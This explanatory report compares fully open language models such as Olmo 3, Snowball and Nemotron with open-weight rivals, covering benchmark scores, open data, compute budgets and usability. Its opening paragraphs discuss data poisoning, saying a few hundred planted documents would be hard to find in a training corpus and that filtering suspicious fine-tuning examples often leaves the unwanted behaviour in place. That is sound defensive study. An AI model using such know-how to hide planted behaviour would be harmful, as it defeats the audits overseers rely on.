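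Open data makes a search possible, but the search would still be hard. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's, 250 documents would be about one in five million, and an auditor wouldn't know which phrase to look for. The data is more useful once somebody has noticed odd behaviour and wants to find its source.

Finding the training examples behind an unwanted behaviour may not be enough to remove it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, compared post-training in Google's Gemini and Olmo and found that deleting suspicious examples often left the behaviour in place. Much of the behaviour came from the older model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not.

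## How far do fully open models lag open-weight ones?

Fully open models lag open-weight models of about the same size, though by less than in early 2025. OLMo 2 32B was far behind its rivals in maths and programming. Nine months later, Olmo 3.1 was close to Qwen 3 32B on most tests. In October 2026, another fully open model's developers estimated that it was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

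Most of the scores below come from Ai2, which also chose the tests.

### OLMo 2 32B in March 2025

In its *OLMo 2 32B* announcement, Ai2 said the model matched or beat two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B. The critic in the OSI forum's thread on the release replied with Ai2's own figures for the base models, in which OLMo averaged 72.9 over ten tests, Qwen 74.9 and Mistral 75.2, even though the Mistral model was a quarter smaller.

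The critic was right about the base models, and the gap with Qwen was probably wider than the averages suggest. Qwen won seven of the ten tests, including MMLU by 83.1 to 74.9. OLMo made up much of the difference on DROP, a reading test, where it scored 74.3 and Qwen scored 53.1. Qwen's low score may reflect the answer format more than its reading ability. When Ai2 tested the models again for its Olmo 3 technical report, Qwen scored 53.7 on DROP when it had to write out the answers and 86.6 when it could pick them from a list. OLMo 2 32B's score fell from 76.3 to 68.6 when it was given the list.

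Ai2 had based its claim on the post-trained model, but that comparison looks no better in hindsight. In the same technical report, OLMo 2 32B beat Qwen 2.5 32B on only two of 16 tests.

Google released Gemma 3 27B the day before OLMo 2 32B came out. In Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, Nathan Lambert wrote that the two had very similar scores as base models but that Gemma was "way better after post-training". Ai2's later tests support him on post-training but show a clear difference between the base models, with Gemma ahead by 41.6 to 20.5 on programming and 63.2 to 53.9 on maths. OLMo was ahead on general question answering.

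### Olmo 3 against Qwen 3

The technical report has these scores for post-trained models:

| Test | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (maths problems) | 49.2 | 80.2 | 87.4 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 0.9 | 13.4 | 22.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 13.3 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 49.9 | 39.0 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
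| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.4 | 36.7 | 31.3 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 84.6 | 74.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 36.4 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 67.3 |

On the full set of 16 tests, Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 32B on seven and lost on nine. Olmo's simple average is slightly higher, at 75.9 to 75.1, but only because it leads by almost 31 points on IFBench. Without that test, Qwen leads by 77.6 to 76.5. Similarly, when Ai2 launched the first Olmo 3 models, Lambert wrote that they were within 1 to 2 points of their Qwen 3 counterparts. Qwen 3 VL 32B, a related Alibaba model that also accepts images, averaged 77.8.

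The base models are harder to compare because Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen 3 32B, so Ai2 compared Olmo 3 32B with Qwen 2.5, from 2024. Olmo 3 was about 3 points behind on maths and 9 behind on programming. Ai2 also set aside four tests that it didn't run on Olmo 3 before release, so it could not have adjusted the model to suit them. Qwen 2.5 scored higher on all four, including a harder version of MMLU (61.1 to 49.7). Some of Qwen's lead could come from test questions in its training data.

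One fully open model, K2-V2, did better than its open-weight rivals on maths. The 70-billion-parameter model from the academic group LLM360 scored 72.9 as a base model, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.0 and no open-weight base model in Ai2's comparison scored above 64.7.

### The gap in late 2026

*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) gives the most direct recent estimate, a lag of nine to fifteen months. Feuer works on Marin, a fully open project whose latest model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token. Across Marin's tests, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13, where lower is better, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS had 8.93. The two are about level, since the ranks would have to differ by 4.14 to be statistically significant. Feuer still estimated a lag because GPT-OSS was by then no longer among the best open-weight models of its size. He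 was assessing his own project's model, but he had little reason to exaggerate how far behind it was.

Feuer's team also tried to adjust the scores for the computation used in training. Snowball then had the best average rank, although its lead over the second model was not significant. The team considers this kind of comparison immature.

The largest open-weight models are much stronger than fully open ones. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 88.3 on a test of tasks done in a computer terminal, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's closed model Sol. Mozilla put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones overall.

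Marin is now trying to train at a larger scale too. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a training run for a 535-billion-parameter model. The parameters and the other values that the training software stores for each one take up almost 8 terabytes of memory, while a single Nvidia B200 chip has about 185 gigabytes. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the finished model would need around 270 gigabytes of memory, far more than most people have at home.

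According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on one GPU scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. Forum members who run models on one GPU therefore have to choose among much weaker models, whether or not they care about open data.

### Nemotron and the missing data

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a useful test case because the company publishes its training recipe and much, but not all, of its data. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promised to release "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 25 trillion tokens, about four times as many as for Olmo 3. It also reports that the base model was significantly more accurate than two open-weight base models of similar size, GLM-4.5-Air and Ling-flash 2.0.

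NVIDIA's documentation page *Stage 0* estimates that the published datasets cover 8 to 10 trillion of those tokens. It gives this as 40–50% of the total, but the figures work out to 32–40%. The missing material includes code that made up about 14% of the total, and some web pages and academic text. NVIDIA advises users to fill the gaps with their own data.

The published part of Nemotron's training data is still about as large as the 9-trillion-token pool from which Ai2 selected most of Olmo 3's training text. Either could be a good source of data for a new model. But outsiders can't repeat Nemotron's training exactly, and a benchmark question they don't find in the published data could still be in the unpublished part.

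Ai2 acknowledges in its technical report that the 7B Olmo 3 base model trails Nemotron Nano on maths and programming, and Lambert called a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron "extremely strong". On Hacker News in June 2026, a commenter called lambda wrote that Nemotron models generally scored higher than Olmo on Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, and that Olmo's developers had used some of NVIDIA's datasets.

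Nemotron's unpublished data could explain why it is better, but so could its different architecture or the far larger amount of text NVIDIA trained it on.

### Practical shortcomings

Context length is the amount of text a model can handle at once, and a short one can make a model awkward to use at home even if it does well on benchmarks. Gemma 3 could take 128,000 tokens in March 2025, while Ai2 had trained OLMo 2 on sequences of only 4,096. Olmo 3 raised the limit to about 65,000, or roughly half of Gemma's. By September 2026 Mozilla was comparing models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, on inputs of a million tokens, though DeepSeek retrieved only 41% of the facts hidden in the text.

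Olmo 3 also comes in only two sizes, 7B and 32B. Willison's 4-bit downloads of them were 4.16 and 18.14 gigabytes. The 32B model is too big for a graphics card with 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory, and the 7B model leaves most of that memory unused. Gemma 3 has a 12B version that suits these cards. OLMo 2 13B is another option, but it is a year older than Olmo 3.

The small model suits some users well. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* explains why Nextcloud, which makes collaboration software, includes the 7B model with its product. The company wanted a model with public training data and didn't want to assume that its customers had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. Marcel Klehr, a software engineer there, would still like better tool use and support for images and other media. Gemma 3 already accepted images in March 2025, and Google said it supported more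 than 140 languages.

Speed was the most obvious problem when Willison tried Olmo 3 32B Think on his own computer. The model took 14 minutes and 43 seconds to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as code, and produced 8,437 tokens, most of them reasoning. The drawing didn't look like a pelican or a bicycle. Qwen 3 32B drew a somewhat better one, but Willison ran it through an online service, so the test doesn't show which model is faster.

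Olmo generated a little under 10 tokens per second, and any dense model of that size would have been about as slow on the same machine. Because its reasoning was long, the response took almost 15 minutes. Ai2's Instruct models answer without writing out their reasoning first, so they are a better choice for everyday questions. The mixture-of-experts design that some forum members had asked for would also shorten the wait.

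Software support seems to be a smaller problem. When it came out, OLMo 2 32B worked with Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models. Forum members couldn't find a GGUF file for Olmo 3 Think at first, but Willison ran the model in LM Studio, a desktop program, two days after its release.

### Why fully open models are behind

Lambert attributes the lag mainly to computing power. He wrote in March 2025 that DeepSeek reportedly had at least ten times as much as organizations like Ai2, and he saw little reason fully open models couldn't compete if they had similar resources.

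Ai2 also says that OLMo 2 32B cost a third as much to train as Qwen 2.5 32B, and that Olmo 3 used about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. Training and evaluating Olmo 3 Think 32B took around 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, which Ai2 prices at $2.75 million, excluding earlier experiments on smaller models. For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same rate.

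These figures suggest that Ai2 spends its money well. They are useful to anyone who wants to train a model, but not to someone who only downloads the finished one.

The lag comes from post-training as well as pretraining budgets, since Gemma 3's biggest advantage over OLMo 2 came from post-training. Feuer writes that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning and that the open-source software for it is less mature than what the leading companies use. Other new labs buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams to build their own systems. His project had to develop its own software and produced more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball.

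Developers of fully open models tend to have fewer people and more to publish and maintain. Olmo 3, Ai2's biggest project yet, had just over 60 authors.

Publishing data also creates legal risks. Lambert wrote that these risks rule out some types of training data. He also wrote that he had repeatedly heard that leading labs can't share their data because they would have to accept either a weaker model or too much legal risk. NVIDIA's promise to release only what it has the right to redistribute fits this explanation. Ai2 says it doesn't collect text from websites that forbid it, including paywalled ones. It is hard to know how much this affects quality.

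Fully open models also depend on open-weight ones. For Olmo 3 Think's preference tuning, Ai2 took the better answer in each pair from Qwen 3 32B and the worse one from a tiny Qwen model. Olmo's strong results against Qwen 3 32B therefore come partly from training on Qwen's answers. As long as Ai2 trains on the output of other developers' models, it will usually have to wait for those models to be released.

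### Will there be another Olmo?

In June 2026, people online discussed whether Ai2 would keep training Olmo models from scratch. Ai2 answered on 9 October, writing that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training with a hybrid mixture-of-experts architecture". The hybrid part comes from Olmo Hybrid, which matched Olmo 3 7B's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens.

Ai2 has also been preparing to train larger models. In May it started using new NVIDIA computers paid for by a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA (Ai2, *Open by design*, 2026). *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced software for training mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters, and described it as one of the core systems behind the next Olmo.

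Still, Ai2 has released little since December 2025 that could replace Olmo 3.1 for people who run models at home. Many items on its news page from August to November 2026 are about scientific research, climate models, satellite data and robots. Its releases since then include the small Olmicro models, which it did train from scratch, and a 4-billion-parameter research agent, DR Tulu 2. On 3 December it added a new family of image and video models, which *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes as having open weights, data and code.

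The next Olmo could give forum members the fully open mixture-of-experts model they wanted, but Ai2 didn't mention the model's size or a release date in its October post. NVIDIA plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027.
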